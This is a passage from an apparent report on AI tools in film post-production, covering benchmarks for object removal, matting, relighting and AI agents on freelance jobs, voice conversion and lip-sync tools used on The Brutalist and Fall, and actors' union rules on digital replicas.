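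Wu and colleagues got more encouraging results from GPT-5.4, whose overall scores correlated at 0.98 with those of 20 volunteers. But this correlation was calculated from the average scores of six systems, one of them terrible, so a judge would need little skill to achieve it. GPT-5.4 rated the two best systems almost equal at preserving the background, whereas the volunteers strongly preferred EffectLearner.

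### What viewers accepted

Ratings by people are probably the best guide to whether a repair would pass, even though each team tested its own system against rivals. Hu and colleagues asked 15 people to score results 0, 0.5 or 1 on whether the object was gone, and again on whether the fill was free of noticeable flaws. SVOR nearly always removed the object, averaging 0.98, but viewers often noticed flaws in the fill, for which it averaged 0.55 and the best system 0.59.

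Chen and colleagues had two experts review results for 195 internet clips and select every result in which the object and its effects were gone and the quality was satisfactory. The experts accepted 59% of DualEraser's results, 48% of SVOR's, 43% of EffectErase's and 37% of ROSE's. Five volunteers accepted 57% of DualEraser's results. The judges saw all the systems' results together, which may have made the weaker ones look worse. DualEraser's 59% is still well below the 80% success rate in the earlier example about checking time, and "satisfactory" is a lower standard than final pixel.

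### Failures the developers report

Several failures involve background that the camera never recorded. When DualEraser removed a horse standing in front of another, it rebuilt the horse behind with breaks in its body. EffectLearner removed a cat from a textured sofa and left the fabric too smooth, with distortions near another cat. In a blurred shot of a dog, EffectLearner also erased parts of some thin poles that should have stayed.

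It can also be unclear what belongs to the object. Fu and colleagues show a person and a dog whose shadows overlap, with a leash between them that could belong to either. An artist who was unsure what to remove would ask the supervisor. Miao and colleagues report that ROSE's output can flicker when there is a lot of movement, and Hu and colleagues warn that SVOR may erase too much if it has a mask for only one frame.

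UnderEraser and DualEraser also fail to correct the motion of objects that a removed person was handling. After either system removes a person playing basketball, the ball continues along its old path. Wu and colleagues cite another 2026 system, Void, designed to delete such interactions as well. For cleanup, however, artists often want to keep the original motion. When a wire is removed, the stunt performer must keep moving as if it were still holding him up.

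### From test clips to film plates

Thin wires are probably rare in the ROSE data, because Miao and colleagues discarded views in which the object covered too little of the frame. Low resolution makes wires even harder to remove. ROSE and UnderEraser trained on frames of 720 × 480 pixels, and EffectErase on 832 × 480. An ultra-high-definition frame of 3840 × 2160 has 24 times as many pixels as a 720 × 480 frame. A wire four pixels wide shrinks to less than one pixel when the ultra-high-definition frame is scaled to a height of 480. EffectLearner works at 1280 × 704, which is still only about a ninth of the ultra-high-definition pixel count. An artist could crop the plate around the wire and process only that part at full resolution, but the crop might cut off a shadow on the far side of the frame.

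The clips are also short, with most of these systems trained on 81 frames, or 3.4 seconds of film at 24 frames a second. The six-second stunt shot would need at least two runs, and the invented bricks would have to match where the runs join. They would also have to match the same wall in the next shot, which none of these benchmarks tests.

Wu and colleagues also stored their training frames as JPEG images, which have 256 levels per colour channel, while professional cameras commonly record 1,024 or more. The extra levels let a colourist brighten a dark wall without producing visible bands. Their masks are pure black and white, without the grey edges that a compositor needs around hair or motion blur.

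The models also alter pixels they should leave alone. On real clips, SVOR's output scored 28.3 dB against the original footage outside the mask, a typical change of about 10 levels out of 255. Some of that change is needed, since removing an object's shadow alters the ground. ProPainter, which leaves shadows in place, scored 36.1 dB. DualEraser scored 55.8 dB in a corner of the frame, a typical change of less than half a level. Pasting the repair into the original plate protects distant areas like that corner, but it can't hide a colour shift at the edge of the repair.

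A model can get a higher PSNR score by leaving out film grain. If the grain in the correct picture varies by about 4 levels around the true brightness, a perfectly smooth patch scores 36.1 dB. A patch with equally strong grain in a different random pattern would look right to a viewer but scores only 33.1 dB, because the two patterns don't match. The British cleanup standard requires artists to restore the grain, so an artist would have to add it to the higher-scoring smooth patch.

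Running time is a smaller obstacle. In Liu and colleagues' timings, UnderEraser took a little over four minutes and SVOR took 31 minutes, both far less than a long manual paint job. The artist still has to prepare the mask, check the result and composite it. DualEraser also takes written instructions, but without a mask its score on ROSE-Bench fell by 3.2 dB and it sometimes removed the wrong thing.

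Revisions could use up much of the time saved. Liu and colleagues ran each system once per clip. They started their own system from a fixed set of random numbers, which makes a run repeatable only if the footage, mask and settings stay the same. If the director likes the new shop window but wants one edge of the repair moved, an artist working by hand can adjust only that patch. Running the system again with a wider mask may change the whole window, and someone then has to check all 144 frames again.

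## Tests of rotoscoping, relighting and complete freelance jobs

A matte for compositing has to be far more exact than a mask for object removal, which can be rough because the software redraws the area around the object. When compositors replace the wall behind an actor, the edge of his matte stays in the picture, and viewers can see where it is wrong.

### From segmentation to matting

Segmentation software identifies which pixels belong to the actor. Meta's SAM2 and SAM3, for example, can follow a person through a shot after someone marks him in one frame. Matting software also estimates how opaque the actor is at each pixel, the α in the compositing equation C = αF + (1 − α)B.

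This second step matters for details such as hair, where a strand can cover only part of a pixel. Suppose a dark strand with a brightness of 0.1 covers 30% of a pixel, and a bright wall of 0.9 fills the rest. The camera records 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. If the wall is replaced with a darker one of 0.2, the pixel should be 0.17. A segmentation program must label the whole pixel as either actor or background. Labeling it as actor carries the 0.66 into the new picture as a bright fringe, while labeling it as background removes the strand.

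A correct composite needs the hair's own colour as well as the correct α. Mixing 30% of the recorded 0.66 with 70% of the new wall gives 0.34, twice as bright as it should be, because the recorded colour still includes the old wall. Each pixel supplies three known numbers (red, green and blue), but the equation has seven unknowns: three for the foreground, three for the background and α. Matting programs estimate the unknowns using what they learned about hair and cloth in training.

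Motion blur creates the same problem over a wider area. A film camera typically exposes each frame for 1/48 of a second, so a hand crossing the picture at 960 pixels a second smears over 20 pixels. The correct matte fades across the smear, and a hard edge there makes the hand look like a paper cut-out.

A matte can also look fine in every single frame and still fail. If α is 0.1 too high along an edge throughout the shot, the edge is slightly thick but steady. If it is 0.1 too high in one frame and 0.1 too low in the next, the average error is the same, but the edge shimmers. Researchers measure this with dtSSD, which compares the change in α between neighbouring frames with the correct change, α*:

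dtSSD = √ average[(change in α − change in α*)²]

The steady matte scores 0 on that edge. The shimmering one is wrong by 0.2 at every step.

### Scores on matting tests

To get correct mattes for testing, researchers mostly composite people filmed against green screens onto other backgrounds. The usual measure is the mean absolute difference (MAD) between the estimated and correct α, multiplied by 1,000. A gradient score measures errors in edge sharpness. Lower is better for both.

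Earlier programs tend to fail at hair in one of two ways. *MatAnyone 2 (2025)* compares two of them on real videos, where one, based on a diffusion model, produced blurry mattes around hair and the other produced hard edges like those of a segmentation mask. The paper's own program trains with a second network that flags both hard edges and places where it confuses the actor with the background.

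*VideoMaMa++* (Lim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) adapted a video diffusion model to turn SAM3's hard masks into mattes. The model needs only one denoising step, far fewer than the object-removal systems. More steps made the mattes worse, and ten steps raised the error (MAD) on one test from 1.7 to 16.6. Longer shots are a bigger problem because the model handles six frames at a time. The same hard mask can fit many slightly different hairlines, so if the program processes each group of frames separately, it may produce a different hairline each time, making the edge jump where two groups meet.

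To prevent these jumps, Lim and colleagues label each frame as finished or still to be refined. Each new group of frames includes a finished matte from the previous group and another from the start of the shot, and the network keeps the new mattes consistent with them. When neighbouring groups were processed independently, their mattes for the same frame differed by 0.71 on the MAD scale. Carrying the finished mattes over cut the difference to 0.26. The 144-frame stunt shot would need about 36 overlapping runs.

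*SnapMat* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently. An adapted version of SAM2 follows the actor at low resolution. A second network then corrects the matte at full resolution, but only along the outline and wherever α lies between 0.05 and 0.95, because solid areas such as the inside of a jacket rarely need correcting. This lets the program process 21.8 ultra-high-definition frames a second on one consumer graphics card, or the whole stunt shot in under seven seconds.

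Both teams tested on YouTubeMatte at 1920 × 1080 pixels and ran MatAnyone 2 and an older program, MaGGIe. Li and colleagues also included *SAM2Matting* (2026), which keeps the tracking and matting networks separate.

| System | MAD (Lim) | Gradient (Lim) | dtSSD (Lim) | MAD (Li) | Gradient (Li) | dtSSD (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3, hard mask only | 2.35 | 14.63 | 3.28 | – | – | – |
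| SAM2Matting | – | – | – | 3.13 | 13.01 | 2.11 |
| MaGGIe | 1.67 | 5.11 | 1.46 | 2.73 | 7.32 | 1.69 |
| MatAnyone 2 | 1.52 | 6.46 | 1.48 | 1.68 | 7.46 | 1.55 |
| VideoMaMa++ | 1.15 | 3.27 | 1.17 | – | – | – |
| SnapMat | – | – | – | 1.27 | 3.58 | 1.22 |

These scores don't show which of the two new systems is better, because MaGGIe's MAD differs by more than 1 between the two tests, while the new systems are only 0.12 apart. The starting masks probably explain part of MaGGIe's difference, since Lim and colleagues gave it masks from SAM3 and Li and colleagues gave it masks from SAM2. Lim and colleagues also started the tracking later in one clip, where a sheet of paper that belongs to the foreground enters halfway through. Developers' rankings of their own systems also need caution. SAM2Matting had the lowest dtSSD in its developers' tests on two other datasets, but on one of these, VideoMatte240K,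 Li and colleagues found that it had the highest of the four systems they compared.

Progress over hard masks is clear, though, especially at edges and in steadiness. A MAD of 1.15 means an average error of about 0.001, but that average covers the whole frame, where most pixels plainly belong to the actor or plainly don't. If all the error fell on 20,000 edge pixels, it would average 0.12 there, compared with 0.24 for the hard masks. An error of 0.12 could still leave a visible fringe between dark hair and a bright wall.

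Harder clips produce larger errors. On the difficult part of V-HIM60, a test set of videos of people, VideoMaMa++ had a MAD of 1.69. MatAnyone 2 had a MAD of 4.73, worse than the 3.91 for SAM3 masks without any matting. VideoMaMa++ also depends on those masks, so if the tracker follows the wrong person for a whole shot, the matte will too.

None of these scores measures the recovered colour of the hair, and green-screen composites are easier to measure than a real street with traffic and haze. Lim and colleagues also looked for jumps between groups of frames in ordinary videos, and found none above chance level in their system's output. They leave a benchmark for smoothness on real footage to future work.

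### Timing artists with and without the tool

Accuracy scores don't directly show how many hours a tool saves, but one company has timed artists. In July 2026 Foundry, which makes the compositing program Nuke, released a rotoscoping plugin called SmartRoto. The artist still divides the actor into shapes by hand and sets a few key frames. SmartRoto moves and bends the shapes in the frames between them. When the artist corrects a shape, SmartRoto keeps that correction fixed and recalculates the frames around it.

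In fxguide's *Foundry’s SmartRoto*, Adam Cherbetji, Foundry's director of product for AI research, says the company brought professional roto artists into its office for two weeks and timed them on a range of shots with ordinary Nuke and with SmartRoto. It randomised the order of the tools, which matters because an artist tracing a shot for the second time already knows its difficulties. By the end of the second week, artists were up to four times as fast with SmartRoto. Cherbetji called that the higher end of what to expect and said they were "consistently twice as fast". *Foundry releases new AI-powered SmartRoto add-on for Nuke* (Thacker, 2026) reported that the launch advertised the higher figure.

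This is better evidence than a demonstration clip, but Foundry sells the plugin, and the article omits the number of artists, the spread of their times and whether a supervisor judged the finished mattes. Foundry had once hoped for a much smaller saving. In *SmartRoto*, its account of an earlier research project with the effects company DNEG and the University of Bath, research manager Ben Kent thought that saving even 25% of an artist's time would be really valuable.

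Digital Media World puts normal manual output at 60 to 100 frames a day. At that rate, the 144-frame stunt shot takes about one and a half to two and a half days. The earlier illustration gave three hours because it assumed that most frames needed no correction. Doubling the speed saves roughly a day on this shot. In the earlier model, the same doubling would cut rotoscoping hours by 41%, with rotoscoping at 30% of all hours and a demand elasticity of 1.

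Foundry kept the artist's shapes because they are easy to adjust. If a supervisor wants the edge of a sleeve moved by two pixels, the artist can drag a control point. An automatic matte is a finished image for each frame, so correcting it may require painting. VideoMaMa++ can now use a corrected matte for one frame to guide the others, although someone still has to find the bad frame. Fxguide's argument that a tool which produces only mattes isn't solving the compositor's problem therefore seems too strong. Artists also have to take over from SmartRoto when something hides the actor completely, and the program can confuse two identical costumes.

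### Batch and whole-film rotoscoping

Batch, an automatic service, grew out of colour grading. Hogg recounts that its co-founder, the colourist Seth Ricart, had struggled on the basketball film *Hustle* to separate players' skin tones from the wooden floor, and had heard that *The Revenant* used rotoscoping on two characters throughout.

A matte that works well for colour grading could fail in an effects shot, because compositing tolerates less error. If a colourist brightens a face by 10%, an error of 0.2 in α changes the pixel's brightness by only 2%. If a compositor replaces the background, the same error puts 20 percentage points too much of one layer into the pixel.

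Batch promises on its website to produce mattes for an entire film in hours instead of weeks. It says its newest model, Batch3, produces better edges and less flicker, and handles overlapping people better. Users can also request mattes of people, skies or cars by describing them in words. Batch sells the mattes for both grading and visual effects, but publishes no error scores or time comparisons. Trade coverage has mostly repeated the company's statements. Newsshooter (2026) similarly repeats a claim by Beeble, another maker, that its tool handles hair detail and motion blur.

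The promised speed is believable. At SnapMat's measured rate, one graphics card could make mattes for one person in all 172,800 frames of a two-hour film in about two hours and 12 minutes. Quality is harder to judge, because a producer needs to know how many of those mattes an artist had to repair.

### Changing the light or the camera after filming

To turn the cloudy stunt shot sunny, software must separate the colour of each surface from the light falling on it:

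recorded brightness = surface brightness × light

A pixel that records 0.2 could show a surface with a reflectance of 0.4 in half light or one with a reflectance of 0.2 in full light. If the shot is relit to full sun, the pixel should rise to 0.4 in the first case and stay at 0.2 in the second. The pixel's value isn't enough to tell which case applies, so the software has to estimate it from the surroundings, such as whether a dark patch is shaped like a shadow.

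One relighting method estimates the depth, colour and orientation of every surface and then calculates the new light as a 3D program would. A matt surface facing the sun receives the full light, and one turned 60 degrees away receives half, since cos 60° is 0.5. Batch is developing more precise depth maps partly for this purpose. Another method gives a video diffusion model the plate and a description or picture of the new light. Developers can train it on rendered pairs that show the same movement under different lights, because an actor can't repeat a performance exactly under each light.

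The two methods make different mistakes. If the first method misidentifies a shadow in the original footage as dark paint, the shadow remains in the sunny version. A generative model may produce a more natural picture, but it can also alter the actor's features or the weave of his jacket. Neither method can determine from the plate alone where a tree outside the frame should cast its shadow.

Moving the camera after filming depends even more on depth. The software places each pixel in 3D space, views the scene from the new position and fills any holes with generated pixels. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, an object at depth Z shifts across the picture by

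shift = f × b / Z

where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. As an illustration, take a moderately wide lens on an ultra-high-definition camera, with f = 3,600, and move the camera 20 centimetres. An actor four metres away shifts by 180 pixels and a wall six metres away by 120. The 60-pixel difference uncovers a strip of wall beside the actor that the camera may never have recorded. If the program overestimates his distance by 5%, he lands almost nine pixels from where he should be. If that error changes from frame to frame, he will appear to slide against the wall.

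Small camera moves are therefore much safer than large ones, which might reveal the far side of the actor's face and force the software to invent part of a performance. In the object-removal tests, leaves and light changed between takes. Researchers testing camera changes can avoid that problem by filming a scene with two cameras at once, generating the second view from the first and comparing the result with the second camera's recording.

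### Complete freelance jobs

Even when a tool does each of these tasks well, a person may still have to plan the job, choose the software and notice if the final file is broken. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves, can deliver complete freelance jobs.

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each has a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. Half the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators compared an AI agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as being at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

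The best agent in October 2025, Manus, managed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables and incomplete work in 36%. Some agents submitted eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes, and others used robotic voice-overs. A house sometimes looked different from one view to the next.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, in November. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

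The rise up to Fable 5 was partly due to a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised drafts. It capped Fable 5's spending at $150 a project. If every attempt had reached the cap, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelance price of $633. Actual spending was lower because the centre set the cap high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it. A client who pays for failed attempts still needs a high success rate for the agent to be cheaper than a freelancer.

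Video and audio production are both among the index's seven largest categories of work, and music composition alone makes up about 6% of the projects. The 41.3% success rate covers all 23 categories, so the rate on video could be much higher or lower. In the 2025 tests, agents did relatively well on some sound jobs, matching or beating the professionals at separating vocals from accompaniment and joining voice-overs to intro and outro music.

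Video was harder. One job was a 60-second animated advert for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voice-over. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models produced smoother animation that followed the sound more closely, but Fable 5's version would still not have passed as finished work. That result predates Fable 5.2.

### How freelance briefs differ from film shots

The advert's only input file was the voice-over, so the agent could invent all the visuals. An artist removing a wire, by contrast, starts with existing footage and has to leave almost all of it unchanged, including the grain. The result also has to match the shots before and after it, which other people may be working on at the same time.

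Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team or conversation with the client, and their standard prompt did not allow the agents to ask questions. Most freelance clients in the index had asked for something one person could finish alone. Film work depends heavily on teamwork and conversation, since several people may work on one shot and directors ask for revisions.

The evaluators' standard of inspection also differs from an effects supervisor's. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison and were told to forgive small flaws of the kind the professional's version also contained. That is reasonable for a $200 commission, but a supervisor can spend as long checking six seconds of film for a single shimmering edge.

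## Dialogue replacement: how the tools work and where they have been used

When the dialogue editor can't rescue a line, such as the one that traffic drowned out in the stunt shot, the actor normally comes back to re-record it in an automated dialogue replacement (ADR) session. Software can now restore the noisy recording, generate the missing words in the actor's voice, or convert another person's reading into his voice. It can also change his mouth movements on screen to match a new recording, but making that recording usually still requires an ADR session.

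### Restoring the original recording

Sound software often works on a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy a recording has at each frequency and moment. Ordinary noise reduction turns down the cells where noise dominates. If a cell has three times as much energy from traffic as from the voice, turning it down weakens both.

Generative restoration is meant to rebuild the quiet consonants that suffer most from this. Developers add noise and echo to clean recordings and train a model to predict the clean version. If a car horn completely covers the first consonant of a word, the model has to guess between "ship" and "chip" from the surrounding sounds. The editor can check the word against the script, but not how strongly the actor stressed it. *Adrien Brody & The Brutalist* (2025), an article by Respeecher, a Ukrainian company that sells voice software, therefore goes too far in promising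 that AI can pull a clear performance "out of any noise".

When restoration succeeds, the production doesn't have to book the actor or a studio, or make a studio recording sound as if it was made on a street. The dialogue editor still has to judge the result and hide the joins.

### Generating the missing words

Speech generators can fill a gap in a recording much as inpainting fills a hole in a picture. The editor marks the ruined words and types what the actor should say. The model then generates the missing speech to match the voice, pace and background of the intact audio on either side. With enough recordings of the actor, a model can also generate a new line in the actor's voice.

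Generating dialogue from typed text removes the most human work, because nobody performs the new words. But the typed text "get down" could be a warning, an order or a joke. An editor can describe the emotion or generate 20 versions and choose one, but the editor is then making decisions that an actor and director would normally make together.

Respeecher's *AI Voice for Film & TV Production* includes a testimonial from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who compared two synthetic versions of his voice. One was generated from text, and the other was converted from a professional's reading. He praised the intonation of the converted version but thought the text-generated one sounded slightly more like him. One testimonial on a seller's website is weak evidence that an actor's reading improves intonation, but the difference makes sense because only the converted version began with a performance.

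### Converting another person's voice

Voice conversion systems differ in detail, but most work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers train a model on recordings of the actor.
2. Another person, the source speaker, performs the line in time with the picture.
3. An encoder turns this performance into a sequence of numbers that describes the speech sounds but carries as little information as possible about who is speaking. The program measures pitch and loudness separately.
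4. The program moves the pitch into the actor's range.
5. A decoder combines the speech sounds, pitch and loudness with the actor's voice and produces a new recording.

A simple way to move the pitch is

new pitch = source pitch × (actor's average pitch ÷ source speaker's average pitch)

If the source speaker's pitch averages 110 hertz and the actor's averages 130, a shout that rises from 110 to 165 hertz becomes one that rises from 130 to 195. The pitch rises by half in both cases, so the shout keeps its emphasis.

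The source speaker supplies the delivery, and often the accent. That helps if the actor mispronounces a language, but the production needs someone who can act the line. Respeecher promises first results within two weeks and revises them after feedback. For one spoiled line, an ADR session is probably quicker if the actor is available. A voice model makes more sense for a television series that can reuse it all season.

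### Regenerating the mouth

Even a good new recording won't match the picture if the audience can see the actor's lips forming different words. Editors usually hide the mismatch by cutting to another character or to the back of the speaker's head. DeepEditor, a program sold by the British company Flawless, instead changes the actor's mouth movements on screen. According to Flawless' *Replace Dialogue While Preserving Performance*, the actor first records the new lines "in a standard ADR session".

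Eric Wilson, who runs visual effects at Flawless, told Hogg how the software changes the picture. It fits a 3D model to the actor's face, including any beard, and tracks it through the shot. The new recording drives an animation of the lips, which an artist can correct by hand. The system can train on as little as one shot, as long as the inside of the mouth is visible. It then generates new pixels for the mouth area. Flawless does not make or alter the sound.

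Walden's *Going Deep*, an article for the American film editors' union magazine, explains how an editor adjusts the result. One control, running from 0 to 100, sets how much of the new mouth movement replaces the old at each moment, and another makes the movement larger for a shout or smaller for a whisper. The editor can make cheap drafts before paying for a cinema-quality version.

DeepEditor changes only the area below the eyes. If the actor nodded and raised his eyebrows on a word that comes at a different point in the new line, the performance will look wrong even if the lip movements are perfect. To test a new line, Rob Hall, an editor who works for Flawless, covers the mouth on the screen with his hand and watches the eyes and body. If he believes the person could have said the line, he expects the change to work.

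DeepEditor can also transfer an actor's facial performance from one take to another, or change the pauses in a line after an editor retimes the sound. Neither use needs a new recording. Scott Mann, the director who co-founded Flawless, told Walden that a few productions were already planning their filming around the transfer tool, because a director who has a good performance from one angle may need only one take from another angle.

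### Tests of emotional speech and lip movement

Researchers commonly measure lip synchronisation with SyncNet, a network that converts a fifth of a second of mouth movement and the accompanying sound into two lists of numbers. The lists are close together if the mouth and sound match. The test then shifts the sound earlier and later and calculates a confidence score:

confidence = median distance across all shifts − smallest distance

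If the smallest distance is 7 and the median is 14, the confidence score is 7. A high score means one alignment fits much better than the others. The score does not measure flickering teeth or a change in the actor's expression, so researchers also ask people to rate the results.

*Geometry-guided Emotion Modulation for Controllable and Photorealistic Emotional Talking Face Generation* (2026) presents GemTalk, which generates talking faces with a chosen emotion. Fifty people rated 100 randomly chosen videos from 1 to 5 for emotion, lip synchronisation, smoothness and how well the face kept its identity. GemTalk outperformed recent competing methods on emotional faces. The researchers also used a program to check whether each face showed the intended emotion. A partial version of GemTalk, built to measure the effect of one component, passed 52% of the time and had a lip-sync confidence of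 6.9. Guessing among eight emotions would succeed about 13% of the time, but a director would not accept the wrong emotion in nearly half of the shots.

The videos came partly from MEAD and RAVDESS, two collections in which actors perform short set sentences in a named emotion, without a story or another actor to respond to. The test used only the front views from MEAD, while film actors turn away, eat and walk through shadows.

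Changing the emotion of a line makes the mouth harder to generate. *CEM-Net* (2025) found that results were much worse when the emotion in the original face clashed with the emotion in the new audio. With some methods, even a slightly emotional starting face distorted the lip movement. Footage of an actor smiling through a friendly line may therefore be a poor starting point for an angry replacement. These programs generate much more of the face than DeepEditor does, so the problem could be larger or smaller in film work.

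Film-dubbing systems are closer to ADR because they generate speech to fit an existing performance. *Towards Authentic Movie Dubbing with Retrieve-Augmented Director-Actor Interaction Learning* (2025) compared its system with five others. Twenty trained raters rated 12 dubbed videos and speech samples from 1 to 5 for how closely their emotion matched the original. Twenty raters is a reasonable number, but 12 clips is so few that a drop from 5 to 1 in one clip's rating would lower the system's average by a third of a point.

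*FunCineForge* (2026) covers more varied film scenes, including scenes with several speakers. It measures whether a generated line gets cut off or runs into another character's turn, either of which would make the line unusable however natural it sounded. Human raters also scored how well the speech matched a written description of its emotion and style, though a line can sound angry, as described, and still be wrong for the scene.

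Automatic emotion scores can miss changes within a line. *Beyond Global Emotion* (2025), which describes a way to control emotion word by word, notes that a common measure averages emotion over the whole recording. A line that starts calmly and ends in fury can score the same as one that starts in fury and ends calmly. The researchers added a measure that tracks the order of emotions, and asked listeners to rate both emotion and naturalness.

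These tests compare the software with an original performance or another program. For ADR, it would be more useful to compare the software's line with the actor's own re-recording, both in the finished sound mix, without telling listeners which is which. Listeners could still prefer a generated voice that loses some emotion, because the actor's re-recording often loses some too.

### *The Brutalist*

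In Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist*, Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones sometimes speak Hungarian. The editor, Dávid Jancsó, is a native speaker and wanted Hungarian audiences to hear no mistakes. In RedShark News' *Why Oscar contender The Brutalist was shot on VistaVision*, he says the filmmakers coached the actors and then tried to re-record the hardest sounds with them. They also tried having other actors replace the lines completely, which "just didn't work". They then used Respeecher, and Jancsó recorded his own voice to supply the correct pronunciation.

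Respeecher says ADR could not match the energy of Brody's original takes, so its engineers kept them and changed only the vowels and consonants that needed correction. In voice conversion, the delivery comes from the source speaker, so short replacements would also have kept more of Brody's timing and emotion than whole converted lines.

Accounts conflict on how much dialogue the software changed. Jancsó said, "Most of their Hungarian dialogue has a part of me talking in there", although he was mainly replacing "letters here and there". TheWrap's *‘The Brutalist’ Editor Admits Film Used AI to Make a Key Part* reported that it understood the software had altered only the reading of a letter, which lasts about two minutes, or 1% of the film. Jancsó's account is first-hand, and he said the team needed Respeecher because there was so much Hungarian dialogue, which is hard to reconcile with a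 single two-minute reading. The software probably changed a small part of many lines.

The corrections took a lot of human work. Respeecher says sound specialists examined the recordings in detail, a Hungarian adviser identified mistakes, and engineers sometimes remade a word several times. Corbet spoke of months of work. Jancsó said an editor could make the same changes by hand in Pro Tools, the standard sound-editing program, but that it would have taken far too long. The tool therefore saved hours of dialogue editing, though without it the production might have corrected fewer sounds instead of paying for those hours.

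The interview appeared during the 2025 awards season and caused an immediate dispute. PetaPixel's *The Use of AI in ‘The Brutalist’ Has Moved Fans to Brand* (2025) reported that some fans called the use of AI a disgrace. They objected that a film about a struggling artist relied on a technology that takes artists' work without permission. Corbet replied that the performances were completely the actors' own, that the team had changed no English dialogue, and that the aim was to preserve the acting in another language. He later blamed the controversy on a "simple miscommunication" in the interview.

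Critics also saw a threat to jobs. In an interview on the American public radio station WYSU (2025), the dialect coach Jane Guyer Fujita said she was not angry about the use of AI. Brody and Jones had already worked with a coach for months, so in this case the software supplemented the coaching. Respeecher now advertises accent correction for productions where six months with a coach isn't enough. A producer might reasonably consider using the software to shorten the coaching, perhaps to three months.

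The dispute did not stop Brody from winning the Oscar for best actor. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, notes that *Emilia Pérez*, a rival that year, had used Respeecher to extend a lead actress's vocal range. The Academy has since clarified that only roles demonstrably performed by humans are eligible for acting awards. This excludes wholly generated performances but leaves open how much an actor's own performance can be corrected. In a British YouGov poll cited by Hannan, 48% of respondents found AI acceptable in filmmaking and 39% did not, but more opposed than supported major awards for films that use it.

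### *Fall* and later productions

Lionsgate, the US distributor of Mann's thriller *Fall* (2022), wanted a PG-13 rating, which admits younger teenagers without an adult, but the film's swearing would have earned it an R. According to a Variety report quoted by JoBlo, Flawless replaced more than 30 swear words with milder ones such as "freaking" and changed a few other lines. It used TrueSync, an earlier program it had built for foreign-language dubbing, and the film was rated PG-13.

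*Synthetic Media AI Transforms ‘Fall’ Movie Rating From R to PG-13* states that the software generated both the voices and the mouth movements, but *Deepfakes Against Profanity* reports that Mann recorded the actors saying the new words. *Fall* probably did need its actors to re-record lines, because Wilson says that Flawless doesn't handle sound.

The work took two weeks, according to TechSpot, which means at least three changed lines per working day. Press reports compared this with reshoots costing millions of dollars, but Mann said the production had neither the time nor the money to reshoot, so the software did not replace any reshoot days for a film crew. Without it, *Fall* would probably have kept its R rating or been released with lip movements that visibly didn't match the dialogue. Mann co-founded the company, so he may have paid less than another director would. The changes were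 also fairly easy, because "freaking" begins with the same lip position as the word it replaces and has the same number of syllables.

Flawless has since done a similar job for the Prime Video comedy *Playdate* (2025). Flawless' *Perfect the Story. Protect the Performance* reports that the company replaced five lines of swearing, which changed the rating from R to PG-13. The producer Jason Benoit says the new rating directly increased the audience. The film reached number one on Prime Video, though it might have done so with an R rating too.

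The technique can also cover a whole film. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Hollywood Discovers Saarbrücken-Based Research for the Film Industry* reports that *Watch the Skies*, a Swedish film with every speaking mouth altered to fit English dialogue, opened in about 100 US cinemas in 2025. This suggests that a production could afford to change dozens of ADR lines in close-up, though the release doesn't show how many viewers noticed the alterations.

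### What the actors' contract requires

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has a film and television contract with the major studios that runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Screen Daily reported that members ratified it with 91.4% in favour. The contract builds on 2023 rules for digital replicas, which are computer copies of a performer's voice, likeness or both.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) says that a producer who wants to use a replica must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use and get the performer's consent. The producer must ask again before using the replica in another project or in a different way, and must usually pay again for use in another project. However, SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) acknowledges that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica, so a star can probably decline more safely than an actor with a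 small part.

The contract lets producers alter a performance without additional consent if the change stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), "scripted" now refers only to a script the performer had received by the last day of performing the scene. In the stunt shot, a producer could rebuild the words that the traffic drowned out under this exception, since they were in the script. If the director rewrites the line a month later, the producer can't use the new script to avoid asking the actor for consent.

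It is less clear whether changing a single word to a milder one requires new consent. Mann told Walden that the union treats insubstantial changes, and material the actor has already recorded, as covered by earlier consent. Flawless's own procedure is stricter. DeepEditor watermarks its output, and the production can remove the watermark for release only after everyone with a right to approve the change, including the actor, has approved it.

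The 2026 contract also extends the protections for scanned replicas to those that studios make from a film's own footage without scanning the actor. The agents' summary mentions only photography here, but the union's definition of a replica includes the voice, so a voice model made from production recordings should also qualify.

The main new payment rule covers replicas that a studio did not create for a film employing the actor, such as a voice model that the actor owns and licenses. The producer must now pay the actor at least the union's daily rate for a performer. The actor also receives residuals, the payments for later showings, if a live performance of the same kind would earn them. This minimum doesn't apply to a replica made for the actor's current film, for example to add two lines, because different rules cover it.

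Until now, studios could use an actor's replica to dub a performance into another language without the actor's consent. The new contract ends this only for films that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027. A studio can still use a replica to dub a film shot in late 2026 into Spanish without asking the actor, although other uses of the replica would require consent.

### Who loses work

The contract protects actors, but not the dialogue editors and ADR mixers whose work the same tools affect. The likely effects depend on which tool a production uses:

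| Tool | Work that remains | Work at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the recording | Dialogue editing | The actor's ADR session and the mixer's work on it |
| Generating words from text | Choosing and editing versions | The actor's session, the mixer's work and small voice parts |
| Converting another voice | A source performance, sound engineering and dialogue editing | The original actor's session and some editing by hand |
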